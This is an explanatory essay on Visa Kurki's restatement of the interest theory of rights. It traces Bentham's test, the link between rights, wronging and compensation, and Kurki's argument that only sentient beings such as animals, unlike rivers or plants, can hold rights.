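# Visa Kurki's interest theory of rights and the question of who can hold rights

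## What a right is, and the theory Kurki set out to improve

The interest theory is one of the two main philosophical accounts of what it is to hold a right. Its central idea is that a person holds a right when someone else's duty protects that person's interests. Visa Kurki, Associate Professor of Jurisprudence at the University of Helsinki, is one of its current defenders. He recalled in the announcement of the Finnish Academy of Science and Letters' Prize for the Humanities 2024 that a bachelor's thesis on Finland's Animal Welfare Act led him to ask whether an animal can have legal rights.

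That is one case of the wider question of who can hold rights. Adults of sound mind clearly can. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about newborn babies, people in a permanent coma, dogs, rivers and computer programs. The dispute is about capacity, meaning whether an entity is the kind of thing that can be owed anything. An entity with that capacity may still lack a particular right. An ordinary adult, for example, has no right to a share of a neighbour's lottery winnings. Deciding whether an entity can hold rights, or whether it has a particular right, requires an account of what a right is.

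### Claim-rights and directed duties

Most such accounts start from Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist who showed in 1913 that lawyers use the word "right" for four different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* (2005, revised 2025) gives an example of each. An employee's right to her wages is a claim-right, because her employer owes her a duty to pay them. A walker's right to pick up a shell on the beach is a liberty, because he has no duty to leave it there. A ship captain's right to order a sailor to scrub the deck is a power, because the order changes what the sailor must do. Civil servants have an immunity when a new government lacks the power to dismiss them.

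Hohfeld thought that only the claim-right was a right in the strictest sense, and the debate that Kurki joined is mostly about claim-rights. Each claim-right comes with a matching duty, and the two describe the same relationship from each party's side. If John has a claim-right that Mary pay him £100, then Mary owes John a duty to pay him £100, and vice versa.

Philosophers call a duty owed to a particular party, as in "owes John", a directed duty. An employer who withholds wages, for example, breaches a directed duty and wrongs the employee, who can expect an apology and compensation. Affluent people may have a moral duty to give to charity, but they do not owe it to any particular person, so someone who gives nothing acts wrongly without wronging anyone in particular.

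Hohfeld did not explain how to tell who a duty is owed to. The Cambridge philosopher Matthew Kramer illustrates the problem in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* (2025) with an imaginary country that places two duties on a well-paid citizen. He must pay each of his living parents at least $5,000 a year, and he must report them to a surveillance agency if they complain about the government. Both duties concern the parents, but he owes only the first to them. Nobody would say that they have a right to have their son inform on them, and a theory of rights has to explain why the two duties differ in this way.

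### Control or interests

Will theorists say that a party holds a right when it has the authority to control the matching duty. H. L. A. Hart, the leading will theorist of the twentieth century, described that authority in three stages. Before any breach, the right-holder can cancel the duty or leave it standing. After a breach, the right-holder can sue or let the matter drop, and once a court has ordered a remedy, can insist on it or give it up. Hart called such a person a "small-scale sovereign" over the duty-bearer's conduct. The parents in Kramer's example could release their son from his duty to pay them, but not from his duty to inform on them.

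The best argument for this view is that it identifies something distinctive. A creditor or a promisee decides whether another person must act, and saying only that the other person has a duty leaves this out. In a 1955 essay, Hart concluded that someone who speaks of the rights of babies or animals "makes an idle use of the expression". On his view, if we mean that people ought not to ill-treat a baby, we can say that, and we gain nothing by adding that the baby has a right. Hart later disavowed the essay, but the objection is serious for interest theorists, because the rights they describe can look like duties restated.

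The will theory excludes many apparent rights. A worker cannot waive the legal minimum wage, so on Hart's account the worker has no claim-right to it. The victim of a crime does not usually control the prosecution, so the criminal law gives the victim no claim-right either. Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher and interest theorist, derided the theory for implying that people have rights over their trinkets, which they can give away, while protections they cannot waive, such as the ban on enslaving them, are not rights. The theory also gives no rights to babies, people with severe dementia or any non-human animals, because they cannot make the choices that control requires.

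Interest theorists start from these cases. They hold that the son owes the $5,000 to his parents because such payments normally benefit parents, whereas a report to the secret police normally harms them. The theory's main attraction is that it recognizes rights where people most need protection, including where the law deliberately denies them a choice or where they cannot make one. It also fits the ordinary thought that having a right is good for whoever has it.

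None of this forces a will theorist to abandon the theory. Kramer concedes that the familiar objections beg the question, since a committed will theorist already accepts that babies hold no rights. He thinks a stronger argument is that the will theory, applied strictly, implies that there are very few claim-rights even in private law, where its supporters think it fits best. Japa Pallikkathayil, in *Rethinking Rights*, doubts that counterexamples will ever settle the dispute. Will theorists can broaden their definition of control, for instance by letting a representative exercise it for a child, and interest theorists can narrow their definition of protecting an interest. Kramer's theory has developed largely through such narrowing.

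### Rights as reasons and rights as conclusions

Interest theorists also differ about what a theory of rights is for. In Joseph Raz's version, which is the most widely cited, a person has a right when some aspect of that person's well-being is a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. The right comes first and justifies the duty. Kramer instead starts with the duties that law or morality already imposes, asks to whom each is owed, and draws conclusions about rights from the answers.

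The protection of journalists' sources shows why this matters. Lawmakers usually justify it by the public's interest in a free press, or by the interests of the sources themselves. If rights are reasons, it is hard to see how the journalist's own interest could be sufficient to ground the duty, as critics of Raz have argued. If rights are conclusions, this difficulty disappears, because a duty can protect journalists whatever purpose led lawmakers to create it. Kurki (2018) suggests in *Rights, Harming and Wronging* that both approaches could be used, Raz's to argue for a legal rule and Kramer's to analyse the rule once it exists. Kurki set out to improve Kramer's approach.

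Kramer summed up his theory in two tenets. The first is that a party holds a legal right only if the matching duty protects some aspect of its situation that is, on balance, typically beneficial for a being of that kind, whether a human individual, a group or a non-human animal. The second, contrary to the will theory, is that being competent and authorised to demand or waive the duty is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding the right.

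The first tenet includes the word "typically" because rights sometimes do their holders no good. MacCormick's example was the owner of slum housing let to protected tenants at rents fixed by law. The property is an embarrassment and more trouble than it is worth, but the owner still has an owner's rights. Kramer imagined a mother whose son has a duty to send her money every month. The money saps her independence, and she sinks into idleness and then alcoholism. If rights depended on actual benefit, she would lose her right once the payments began to harm her, and her son could stop paying without wronging her. Kramer and MacCormick avoid that result by asking what duties of this sort normally do for people in that position.

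### Mary, the grocer and Bentham's test

This condition would give rights to too many people. In Kurki's example, Mary lives on social security and regularly spends part of her monthly benefit at the only grocery store in the area. The state has a duty to pay her, and the payment is good for both Mary and the grocer. If typical benefit were enough for a right, the grocer would hold a right that the state pay Mary, and the state would wrong the grocer by failing to pay her. The same reasoning would extend to the grocer's suppliers. No interest theorist accepts this, so each of them needs a principled way to exclude the grocer.

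Some theorists count as right-holders only those whom the lawmaker meant to benefit. Kramer wanted a method that did not depend on the lawmaker's aims. He developed one from Hart's interpretation of remarks by Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, and named it Bentham's test. Kurki doubts that the present version owes enough to Bentham to deserve the name. The test is based on the facts that would prove a breach of the duty. In Kramer's 2010 version, a party holds the matching right if and only if at least one set of facts minimally sufficient to prove a breach includes that party's undergoing something typically detrimental at the hands of the duty-bearer.

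A set of facts is sufficient if it proves the breach. It is minimally sufficient if it proves the breach but would no longer do so if any one fact were removed. Mary's case involves three relevant facts.

| Fact | Do the other two prove the breach without it? | Who typically suffers by it? |
|---|---|---|
| The state has a duty to pay Mary her benefit on a certain date. | No. Failing to pay money that one does not owe breaches nothing. | Nobody |
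| The state has not paid Mary on that date. | No. The state may have paid, and Mary may have cut her spending for some other reason. | Mary |
| Mary buys less from the grocer than she otherwise would have. | Yes. | The grocer |

All three facts together prove the breach, but they are not a minimal set, because the third is not needed. An official who has the benefit rules and the payment records can establish the breach without visiting the shop. Without the third fact, the set still contains something typically bad for Mary, the missing payment, but nothing bad for the grocer. Mary therefore holds the right and the grocer does not. The grocer's loss may be real, and even easy to foresee, but it is a consequence of the breach, whereas Mary's going without the money is part of the breach itself.

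Kramer's first version of the test, published in 1998, required only facts sufficient to prove a breach. He added the minimality requirement after the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan raised a kind of counterexample in 2005, of which Kurki gives his own version. Quentin owes Jack £100 and does not pay, and Jack's grandmother Irene, who has an interest in her grandson's good fortune, is worse off as a result. Proving that Irene suffered because Quentin did not pay Jack is sufficient to prove the breach, so the 1998 test would have given her a right of her own that Quentin pay Jack. Under the 2010 wording, her loss does not give her a right, just as the grocer's does not, because the non-payment can be proved without mentioning her.

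The test applies only to a duty that already exists, and Kramer accepts that showing a duty exists requires a theory of law and of legal interpretation. Simon Ewers (2025), in *What's Wrong with Bentham's Test?*, objects that such a procedure sorts right-holders from bystanders without explaining what rights are for, and that Kramer is left with either no theory or an implausible one. This objection has some force against anyone who hoped the test would explain why people should have rights, but less against Kramer's narrower aim of finding out to whom an existing duty is owed.

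A second limit of Bentham's test is that it does not by itself exclude grass from holding rights. A law against walking on a lawn protects the grass, and any proof that someone broke the law will include a fact that is bad for grass. Kramer excludes grass by separately requiring that a right-holder have ultimate value, meaning value that does not derive from the value of anything else. Bentham's test does not justify that requirement.

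### How to judge a theory of rights

Choosing between two rival theories, each with several versions, requires a standard. Kurki points out that legal rights, unlike atoms, are not natural kinds. People create them by making law and use the word "right" for several different things, so no discovery about the world could show that one definition is the true one. Theorists also do not define the word however they please, since they constantly appeal to how people speak and to which rights people think exist.

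Kurki calls the activity "explication", the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. Carnap set four standards for the new concept. It should be similar to the everyday one, exact, fruitful (it connects with other concepts and helps to make sense of them), and simple.

Theorists weigh these standards differently, which explains much of the deadlock. Leif Wenar, a critic of both theories, cares most about whether a theory fits the ordinary understanding of what rights there are. Kramer thinks that everyday usage causes confusion and that philosophers need a stricter vocabulary. Hart was willing to deny that babies have rights so that the concept of a right would have a distinct use. In Carnap's terms, Hart's charge of idle use is that the interest theorist's concept of a right is unfruitful, because it connects to nothing that the concept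 of duty doesn't already connect to.

Kramer's theory did well on similarity and exactness but was weaker on simplicity, since applying it meant first identifying everyone who typically benefits from a duty and then using Bentham's test to remove most of them. In his 2018 article, Kurki tried to simplify the theory by making the test the whole theory, and to answer Hart by appealing to the connection between holding a right and being the one wronged when the duty is breached.

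## Kurki's 2018 restatement and the link between rights and wronging

Kurki argues that Bentham's test can serve as the whole theory, without Kramer's first step of listing everyone who typically benefits from a duty. The test picks out only parties for whom something in the breach is typically bad, and those parties typically benefit when the duty-bearer complies, so listing the beneficiaries first never changes the result.

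Kurki calls his version of the theory Formulation 1. A party X holds the right that matches an existing duty if and only if:

- (i) X is capable of holding rights, and
- (ii) some minimally sufficient set of facts proving a breach includes something typically detrimental to beings like X.

He also gives a positive version, Formulation 2, in which the test is whether the proof that someone complied with the duty includes something typically beneficial to beings like X. The two formulations give the same results because Kurki counts missing out on a benefit as a detriment, as when the state fails to pay Mary, and escaping a harm as a benefit.

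Kurki includes condition (i) because Kramer and Raz both hold that having interests is not enough to make something a potential right-holder. In the article, he expressly declines to say who meets the condition.

Kramer had come close to the same simplification in 2010, when he stated Bentham's test using "if and only if", apparently without meaning to offer a complete account of rights. His 2024 book does give necessary and sufficient conditions and, as Ewers notes, describes Bentham's test as a "notational variation" of the interest theory, no longer as an addition to it.

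### Unknown owners, grandmothers and waivers

Kurki found one case in which the theory needed an amendment. Suppose Andrew sets fire to Britta's house. To convict him of arson, a prosecutor must prove that the house belonged to somebody else, but need not prove that it belonged to Britta. A set of facts minimally sufficient to prove arson may therefore include nothing bad for Britta in particular, and without an amendment she would then have no right that Andrew not burn her house down. The amendment, which Kurki credits mainly to Kramer, allows the proof to identify the victim by description. The set includes a loss to whoever owns the burnt house, and further evidence shows that the owner is Britta.

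If a fire next door is typically bad for a householder, describing Britta as "Carl's neighbour" would seem to give Carl a right as well. Kurki rules this description out because it includes facts that nobody needs in order to prove arson, such as Carl's existence.

In 2007 Kramer answered Sreenivasan's argument about grandmothers by requiring that a right-holder have a "personal stake" and not merely an interest in someone else's good fortune. Kurki points out that this extra rule is unnecessary because minimal sufficiency already excludes Irene the grandmother.

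In Sreenivasan's other case, a man promises his brother that he will pay their sister, and the brother can waive the promise. Because the brother could have released him, the fact that the sister was not paid does not prove a breach, and neither does any loss to the brother. Sreenivasan concluded that Bentham's test gives nobody a right here, not even the brother, who received the promise. Kurki answers that a detriment need only be one member of the set of facts that proves a breach, and that this set will also include the fact that the brother did not waive the duty.

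McBride (2020), in *The Unavoidability of Evaluation for Interest Theories of Rights*, agrees that Sreenivasan's argument from waiver fails, but he thinks minimal sufficiency alone does not defeat it. In his view, one must add that the test starts from a duty that exists in the actual case, so it does not matter that the brother might have cancelled it.

McBride's stronger objection concerns the brother's own right. Kurki excluded the grandmother because one can prove the non-payment without mentioning her disappointment. But one can also prove it without mentioning that it set back the brother's interests as the person who received the promise. If redundancy disqualifies her, it seems to disqualify him too, and he is the clearest right-holder in the case. An interest theorist could rule that only his interest counts, but that would be a judgement about the value of their interests, which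 minimal sufficiency was supposed to make unnecessary.

In *The Interest Theory of Rights*, Kurki (2021) replied that he had never claimed that non-payment alone proves the breach. Non-payment is one of several facts in a set, which also includes the fact that nobody with the power to waive the duty has done so.

On this reply, the brother can still hold a right. Non-payment is a breach only because of the promise, so a full proof must show that the man did not do what he had promised his brother he would do. That fact involves the brother, and nothing in the proof involves the grandmother. But the reply also requires that it is typically bad for someone when another person breaks a promise to him, even if the money was for a third party. Most people would accept this, and McBride does not find it clearly circular, but it is a judgement about what is good for people. Kurki acknowledges that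 Kramer's theory has included a "thin evaluative stance" since 1998. McBride's general conclusion that interest theorists cannot avoid evaluation therefore still holds.

### The injured baby

In the second half of the 2018 article, Kurki argues that the interest theory explains civil compensation and the will theory does not. He chose compensation because it belongs to private law, where the will theory is supposed to be strongest.

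Kurki starts from a distinction that Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, drew between harm and wrongful harm. A flood can harm people, and a company can harm its competitors by making better products, but neither wrongs anyone. On Feinberg's account, one person wrongs another by violating their right without justification or excuse. Kurki adds what he calls the harm-compensation principle, which holds that a person can have a right to civil compensation only if someone has wrongfully harmed them or they acquired the right by transfer. The principle allows for wrongs that go uncompensated. The law excuses some wrongful conduct and ignores other kinds, such as infidelity.

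In Kurki's test case, Gilly wrongfully injures a baby named Sam and so has a duty to pay £5,000. Kurki asks whose right Gilly violated, whom she wronged, and who holds the right to the money. An interest theorist can answer "Sam" to all three questions. Any proof that Gilly breached her duty not to mistreat Sam includes the fact that something typically bad for human beings happened to him. Sam is also the one who would lose if she did not pay, because his guardians will manage the money but must use it in his interests.

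Proponents of the will theory who deny that babies have rights cannot give these answers. One of them, Carl Wellman, admitted to "a period of intellectual and emotional crisis" after realizing that his theory implied babies have no rights. Kurki considers what they could say instead.

Hillel Steiner holds that the rights we attribute to children really belong to their representatives or to officials. On this view, Gilly violated the rights of Sam's parent. Kurki can think of only one explanation, that Sam is the parent's property, but a person can control a duty without owning what it protects, as trustees do. Even so, Steiner's view implies that someone who batters a baby wrongs only the parent. It also fits the law badly. In civil-law countries the child owns the compensation and the parent's creditors cannot take it, and in common-law countries it would probably go into a trust for the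 child.

Hart's early essay suggests instead that Gilly owed her duty to nobody in particular, but then it is hard to see why she must compensate anyone. Nor could she owe the £5,000 to nobody in particular. A settlement might require her to give the money to a charity of her choice, but tort law does not impose duties like that. If she must pay the state or the parent, she owes compensation to a party that was not owed the original duty, and Kurki thinks private law should direct both duties to the same party.

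Finally, a will theorist could accept that Gilly wronged Sam but deny that she violated any of his rights. Kurki calls this separation of wrongs from rights strange but conceivable, and says that anyone who adopts it must explain what wronging is.

Hart later allowed that infants have legal rights. In *Essays on Bentham* (1982) he wrote that representatives exercise an infant's powers on the infant's behalf. He argued that the powers still belong to the infant, because what the infant could have done as a competent adult determines what the representative may do, and because the child takes over the powers on growing up without any transfer. On this view, Sam can hold the right to the £5,000.

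Kurki replies that people with severe and permanent mental disabilities are a problem for Hart's account, since they will never take over the powers that others exercise for them. If the account excludes them, the difficulty about Gilly and Sam returns with a disabled adult in Sam's place. If it includes them, it gives rights to people who have no will of the relevant kind, so their representatives can serve only their interests. It is then hard to see why animals could not hold rights in the same way. Kurki cites a newspaper report that 27 American states allowed trusts for pets in 2005. The trustee exercises powers on the pet's behalf, much as Hart described for infants. Kurki is willing to say that these pets have rights, but he doubts that a theory with this result is still a will theory.

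### Wrongs without rights

A will theorist's best reply to the case of Gilly and Sam is that someone can be wronged without having a right violated, a view other philosophers have defended for other reasons. Simon May, whom Kurki quotes, suggested in 2015 that perhaps only agents can hold rights, but that a woman who mistreats her dog could still wrong it. Nicolas Cornell argues for separating wrongs from rights at length in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart* (2025).

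In a Jotwell review of Cornell's book, Sandy Steel lists the features by which Cornell identifies a right, including the right-holder's power to waive the duty and to demand that others perform it. In one of Cornell's examples, a man lies to a customer he dislikes, saying that a closed bridge is open. A colleague overhears him and later that day has an asthma attack, heads for the hospital by way of the bridge, and ends up in great distress. Cornell thinks that the liar wronged her, since he owes her an apology and she can fairly resent him. But Cornell also thinks that she had no right the liar could have taken into account, because he could not have foreseen the effect on her. Steel is less sure. He thinks her grievance would be weaker if the man had merely been careless, and suggests that everyone may have a right not to suffer serious distress because of a lie.

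If Cornell is correct, a will theorist can say that Gilly wronged Sam and must pay for that reason, even though Sam had no rights because he could not waive or demand anything. Sam's guardian would hold the right to the £5,000 and have a duty to spend it on him. This position is coherent, and it avoids the conclusion that someone who batters a baby does the baby no wrong. But it contradicts the harm-compensation principle, because Gilly wronged Sam while the guardian holds the right to compensation.

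Kurki did not respond to Cornell's earlier work because, he said, it was about moral rights and his own article was about legal ones. Limiting the article to legal rights helps him, as the famous American tort case *Palsgraf* illustrates. Railway employees carelessly pushed a passenger onto a train and dislodged his package of fireworks, which exploded and toppled a set of scales onto Palsgraf at the end of the platform. The court refused her compensation because the employees could not have foreseen the risk to her. According to an earlier review in Jotwell, most philosophers side with the court, reasoning that she was entitled to a remedy only if the employees had wronged her, and that they had wronged her only if they had violated one of her rights. Cornell thinks that the employees wronged her without violating her rights. Kurki could still be correct about the law even if Cornell is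 correct about morality.

### Wrongs without harm

Interest theorists also have to explain wrongs that harm nobody. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses an example from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, Ripstein lets himself into your home with burglary keys that do not damage the lock, and naps in your bed wearing a hairnet and hypoallergenic pyjamas. He clearly wrongs you without harming you.

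Formulation 1 can accommodate this because it requires only that the breach include something typically detrimental. Strangers who let themselves into people's homes typically harm them, if only by depriving them of privacy and security. Proof of a trespass requires only that someone entered without permission, so the minimality requirement removes the hairnet as a redundant detail. This answers the possible objection that spotless, undetected naps are typically harmless.

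Kurki makes a similar point about nominal damages. Common-law courts award a symbolic sum, typically about £1, to a claimant who has suffered a wrong but no loss that money can compensate. Sometimes the defendant has harmed an interest that has no price. In other cases the defendant has committed a breach of duty that is typically bad for people in the claimant's position but did not harm this claimant. Formulation 1 gives the claimant a right in both situations. A will theorist can also explain the awards, at least for competent adults, so the awards show only that the interest theory can account for harmless wrongs.

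Healey's reason for looking beyond the individual case is that people's interests in privacy and autonomy entitle them to reject a rule that would let strangers use their beds. They can therefore legitimately expect others to stay out, and anyone who defies that expectation wrongs them even if that particular intrusion does no damage.

Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, argues that appealing to what normally happens does not solve the problem. His target is theories like Raz's, in which a person's well-being justifies the duty, but one of the repairs he rejects is close to Kurki's use of "typically". He imagines a hitman who shoots a victim while a second hitman waits to do it if the first fails, so the victim is no worse off than she would otherwise have been. If agencies always sent hitmen in pairs, that would be normal for their victims, yet each victim surely has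 a right that the first hitman not shoot her. Bowen's more realistic example is a kind of factory that always appears in clusters, so each one causes pollution damage that its neighbours would have caused anyway.

Kurki can answer the hitmen case because Formulation 1 concerns what is typically bad for beings like the victim. If that means human beings in general, a fatal shooting is typically bad for them, even though it makes no difference to the few whom the agencies target. The factory case is harder for him because, if such factories always cluster, pollution from any one of them typically leaves people no worse off than they would have been without it. Kurki could say that poisoning is bad for people regardless of what would otherwise have happened, but he would then need an account of harm that does not depend on such comparisons, which his article does not provide.

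Another of Bowen's examples raises the question of what "typically" means. A woman plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate as the target, and the gun does not fire. If "typically" means "in most cases", the housemate may have no right against this, because most pulls of the trigger hurt nobody. Kurki could count exposure to danger as a detriment, although Bowen denies that mere risk is harmful.

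Bowen proposes that a right against an action requires only that the action could easily have left the right-holder worse off. This explains the housemate's right, but it may also imply too many rights. In Bowen's example, an airline attendant, out of dislike, refuses to let a passenger board a plane that then crashes. The passenger has a right against such treatment, but Bowen's condition might also give her a right to be turned away, since boarding would have killed her. He relies on further conditions to prevent this.

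Fornaroli (2025), in *The Moral Magic Problem in Theories of Rights*, objects to Formulation 1 on more general grounds. He imagines a rich country that gives every citizen enough money at eighteen to live comfortably for life. Officials who withheld one citizen's payment would seem to wrong that citizen. But the citizen's interest in lifelong comfort cannot explain why, because countries without such a scheme do nothing wrong. He argues that defining wronging as the violation of a right, as he takes Feinberg and Kurki to do, does not help, because it makes the link between the two a tautology.

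Fornaroli's objection bears on Kurki's answer to Hart's charge that interest theorists make "idle use" of the word "right". Kurki replies partly that the same charge could be made against will theorists, since their talk of rights could be replaced with talk of powers. His main answer is that the concept of a right connects duties with wronging and compensation. If wronging is only another name for violating a right, the connection with wronging is empty, but the connection with compensation still has content. Saying only that Gilly had a duty not to injure Sam does not settle whether she must pay him, his parent or the state, which matters in practice.

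## Which beings can hold rights: animals, plants, rivers and companies

The 2018 article did not explain condition (i), the capacity to hold rights. In *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, Kurki (2022) argues that, with some exceptions, only sentient beings have that capacity. A sentient being has experiences and a point of view from which things go well or badly for it. The 2022 article is mainly about rivers and other natural areas that legislatures and courts have declared legal persons, but its argument also covers animals, plants and companies.

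Kurki complains that lawyers tend to skip the question of which beings can hold rights. Many legal scholars take for granted that a forest could have legal rights and discuss only whether it should, while philosophers find it hard to say whether a forest could have moral rights.

### Ultimate value and sentience

Raz and Kramer both hold that only something of ultimate value can have rights. Raz distinguishes three kinds of value. A computer has instrumental value for its owner because of its good consequences. A work of art can have intrinsic value, which does not depend on consequences, although the work is still valuable to someone. Both kinds derive from ultimate value, which does not derive from anything else.

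Raz gave the example of a man and his companion dog, whose relationship may have good consequences and may also be valuable in itself. He traced both kinds of value to the man's well-being, though he noted that some people would count the dog's well-being as a source too. Kurki does count it, and he holds that the dog can have rights, which Raz's view rules out. Kurki agrees that a forest can have intrinsic value, beyond its usefulness, for the sentient beings connected with it, but he denies that it has ultimate value.

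This does not yet explain why sentience should matter so much. Kurki's explanation relies on the connection between holding a right and being the one wronged when the duty is breached. It has three premises:

- Only an entity that others can wrong can hold a right.
- Others can wrong an entity only if it has a stake in how things go for it.
- Only sentient beings have such a stake.

If all three are true, trees, rivers and ecosystems cannot hold rights.

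Kurki supports the first premise with the example of a guardian who must manage an infant's money for the infant's benefit. A guardian who squanders the money wrongs the infant, and Kurki thinks nobody could explain their relationship without the idea of wronging. The premise is that every right-holder can be wronged, not that only right-holders can be, so it is compatible with Cornell's examples of people who are wronged without having had a right.

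To explain what it means to have a stake, Kurki quotes the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock, who writes that it matters to sentient beings how we treat them, whereas plants are indifferent even to treatment that harms them. A reviewer of the article pointed out that "matters" might mean the being is aware of its own suffering, which would require self-consciousness. Kurki takes Steinbock to mean only that the being has experiences. The stricter reading would exclude newborn babies and probably most animals.

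### Plants, flames and hurricanes

The third premise is the most disputed. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor held that every organism, conscious or not, is organised to keep itself alive and therefore has a good of its own. A drought, for example, is bad for an oak whether or not anybody cares about the oak. Taylor concluded that plants could hold legal rights, but he denied them moral rights because plants cannot insist on their rights. He seems to have denied ecosystems even legal rights, so his view would not support rights for rivers.

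Kurki cites Sune Holm's objection that if maintaining oneself is enough for having interests, flames and hurricanes have them too, and it is absurd to think that we could owe a hurricane anything. A defender of Taylor could answer that natural selection gave the oak's roots and leaves their functions, and that no part of a hurricane has a function in this sense. Katie McShane, whose classification of theories of interests Kurki uses, has argued against basing interests on such functions.

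Kurki can allow that plants have a good of their own and still deny that anyone can wrong them. He uses the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's distinction between functional and final good. Something is good for an object in the functional sense when it helps the object do what it is for, as a whetstone is good for a knife and petrol is good for a car. Rain is good for plants in a similar way. Something is good in the final sense when it is worth having for its own sake. Animals have a final good because they experience their own condition as good or bad. A plant, like a car, has no point of view. Kurki concludes that neglecting a plant in breach of a duty harms it in no stronger sense than damaging another person's car harms the car.

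The best case for the wider view begins with a difference between the plant and the car. Korsgaard says that what is good for an artefact depends on some further good, such as the driver's, whereas we can explain why rain is good for a plant without appealing to any good beyond the plant's own. Kramer goes further and says that anything whose situation can improve or get worse has interests, including rivers, fine paintings and elegant buildings. He then denies that paintings and buildings can hold rights, because they lack ultimate value.

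Bowen (2022), in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, argues that the choice between narrow and wide definitions of "interest" is largely terminological. One theorist may say that because a painting is not conscious, it has no interests, while Kramer can say that it has interests but that they do not qualify it for rights. If Bowen is correct, showing that trees have interests does little to support the claim that they have rights. A defender of that claim has to show that someone can wrong a tree.

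That defender could reply that "stake" is ambiguous. If having a stake means only that things can go better or worse for an entity, a tree has one, and the third premise is false. If it means that things matter to the entity from its own point of view, the third premise is true, but the second premise needs more support. In Ripstein's example, an intruder who naps in a householder's bed wrongs her even if she never finds out and her experience never changes. If someone can be wronged without feeling it, it is not obvious why only beings that can feel can be wronged.

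Kurki could answer that the householder has a point of view from which her privacy matters, even when she doesn't know she has lost it, whereas nothing matters to the tree. This is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about what wronging involves. Kurki concedes that there may be some explanation of how people can wrong a non-sentient organism.

Harming a tree could be wrong even if trees have no rights. Bowen points out that even if animals could not hold rights, we could have duties not to harm them, and some of those duties could be for the animals' own sake. The same could be true of an oak. A person who felled it might act wrongly, but would not wrong the oak, and nobody could reasonably feel resentment on its behalf.

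### Animals and the laws that protect them

A sentient animal can hold rights, but it holds one only if somebody owes it a duty. Kurki argues that people in most countries already owe animals such duties. Animal welfare laws typically forbid causing animals unnecessary suffering. To prove that someone broke such a law by beating a dog, one must show that the dog suffered. Suffering is typically bad for dogs, so the dog holds a right under Formulation 1. The statutes do not usually mention rights, but Kurki replies that if the same duties protected humans, we would say they gave humans rights. On his approach, the lawmakers' reasons are also irrelevant, whereas on Raz's it could matter whether they acted for the animals' sake or to protect public morals.

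Some of the disagreement over whether animals already have legal rights is smaller than it looks. In a 2019 book on legal personhood, Kurki criticized two leading advocates of animal rights, Steven Wise and Gary Francione, for holding that animals have no legal rights because they are property. In *Shaving Ockham*, a review of the book, Fasel replies that Wise and Francione both accept that welfare laws create rights of a sort. Wise wrote in 1998 that criminal statutes in some places had already created claim-rights for animals. Francione agreed that a simple application of Hohfeld's scheme would give animals "all sorts of rights", but thought these too weak to deserve the name. For him, a true right bars others from sacrificing the holder's interests for their own benefit.

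A ban on *unnecessary* suffering protects animals little, because people can argue that farming or research makes the suffering necessary. Kurki agrees that animals' existing protections are very limited, so he and Francione differ mainly about whether to call them rights. Kurki disagrees more deeply with Raz and the will theorists, who deny that animals can hold rights at all.

A being's capacity to hold rights does not ensure that courts will recognise them, as an American case shows. In 2022 New York's highest court refused to apply habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, to Happy, an elephant who had lived in isolation for decades. Five judges held that the procedure protects human beings and that Happy is not a "person". Prall (2025), in *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood*, notes that two dissenting judges thought Happy had a right to liberty whether or not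 she was a legal person.

Kurki's theory makes the dissenters' position coherent, because it allows an animal to hold a few rights without being a legal person. In his usage, a legal person has a large share of the rights and duties that human beings and companies have. The theory does not show, however, that the dissenters were correct. Happy can hold a right to liberty, but whether she has one depends on whether New York law imposes a duty not to confine her. Prall argues on grounds of justice that American law should recognize sentient animals' rights to bodily integrity, some degree of liberty and probably life, and that legal personhood might follow later.

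### The Whanganui River

In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, which can own property and enter into contracts. The law reflects the Māori understanding of the river as a spiritual being. The Australian state of Victoria instead created a separate legal person, the Victorian Environmental Water Holder, to manage water for the benefit of rivers and wetlands. Kurki argues that the New Zealand arrangement, correctly described, also involves a legal person separate from the river. The administrators of Te Awa Tupua have real duties, but they cannot owe them to the river.

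In Kurki's view, the river's administrators owe their duties to a collective made up of the sentient beings that depend on the river. Administrators who allowed a factory to poison the water would wrong this collective. Kurki thinks that similar arrangements elsewhere may have no beneficiary, only a purpose for their administrators to carry out, as some foundations do.

Kurki's own test makes it hard to say that the duty is owed to the collective beneficiary. If the administrators must keep the river healthy, one can prove a breach by showing that they neglected it and that it deteriorated, without mentioning anyone downstream. The people and animals who suffer then seem to be in the same position as the grocer in Mary's case, whose loss did not create a right. Kurki could reply that the duty is to manage the river for those who depend on it, so harm to them is part of the breach. That depends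 on how one interprets the legislation. If the duty is only to keep the river healthy, it seems more accurate to say that the administrators owe it to nobody.

Kurki does not oppose such laws. Christopher Stone pointed out in a 1972 article on the standing of trees that a polluter may harm many people, but each too little to make suing worthwhile. A single body that can sue on everyone's behalf solves that problem. Kurki thinks that in most cases legislators can create one without declaring the river a person, but that the declaration may still be justified as a sign of respect. He compares this to the choice between "marriage" and "civil partnership", where the label can matter even when the legal rights are identical. In his view, a state can respect the Māori understanding of the river in this way while legal theorists describe the result differently.

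### Can a legislature make anything a right-holder?

Many lawyers would object that New Zealand's parliament has already settled the matter. Michael Hartney, whom Kurki quotes at length, put this position directly in 1991: "Whatever legal authorities say is a legal right, is a legal right." Hartney argued that if a statute gives rights to trees, then trees have legal rights, whether or not anyone thinks this is morally defensible or even morally possible. Siltala (2021) also defends a conventionalist view against Kurki in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*.

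There is a good case for Hartney's position. Legislatures and courts create legal rights, and a philosophical argument cannot repeal a statute. A theorist who claims that parliament failed to confer the rights it enacted may seem to have confused a theory of law with the law. Kurki also says that legal rights are not natural kinds that we discover, which appears to support Hartney.

Kurki replies that a judge working out the consequences of a statute may need to reason as if its assumptions were true, but a theorist describing those consequences need not share them. In Kurki's example, a country's corrupt elite set up a legal person called the Great Spaghetti Monster, announce that it is a god entitled to public money and tax breaks, and appoint themselves as its representatives. A judge may have to apply these rules, but a theorist would be foolish to conclude that there is now a monster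 with rights, since the rules only channel money to the elite.

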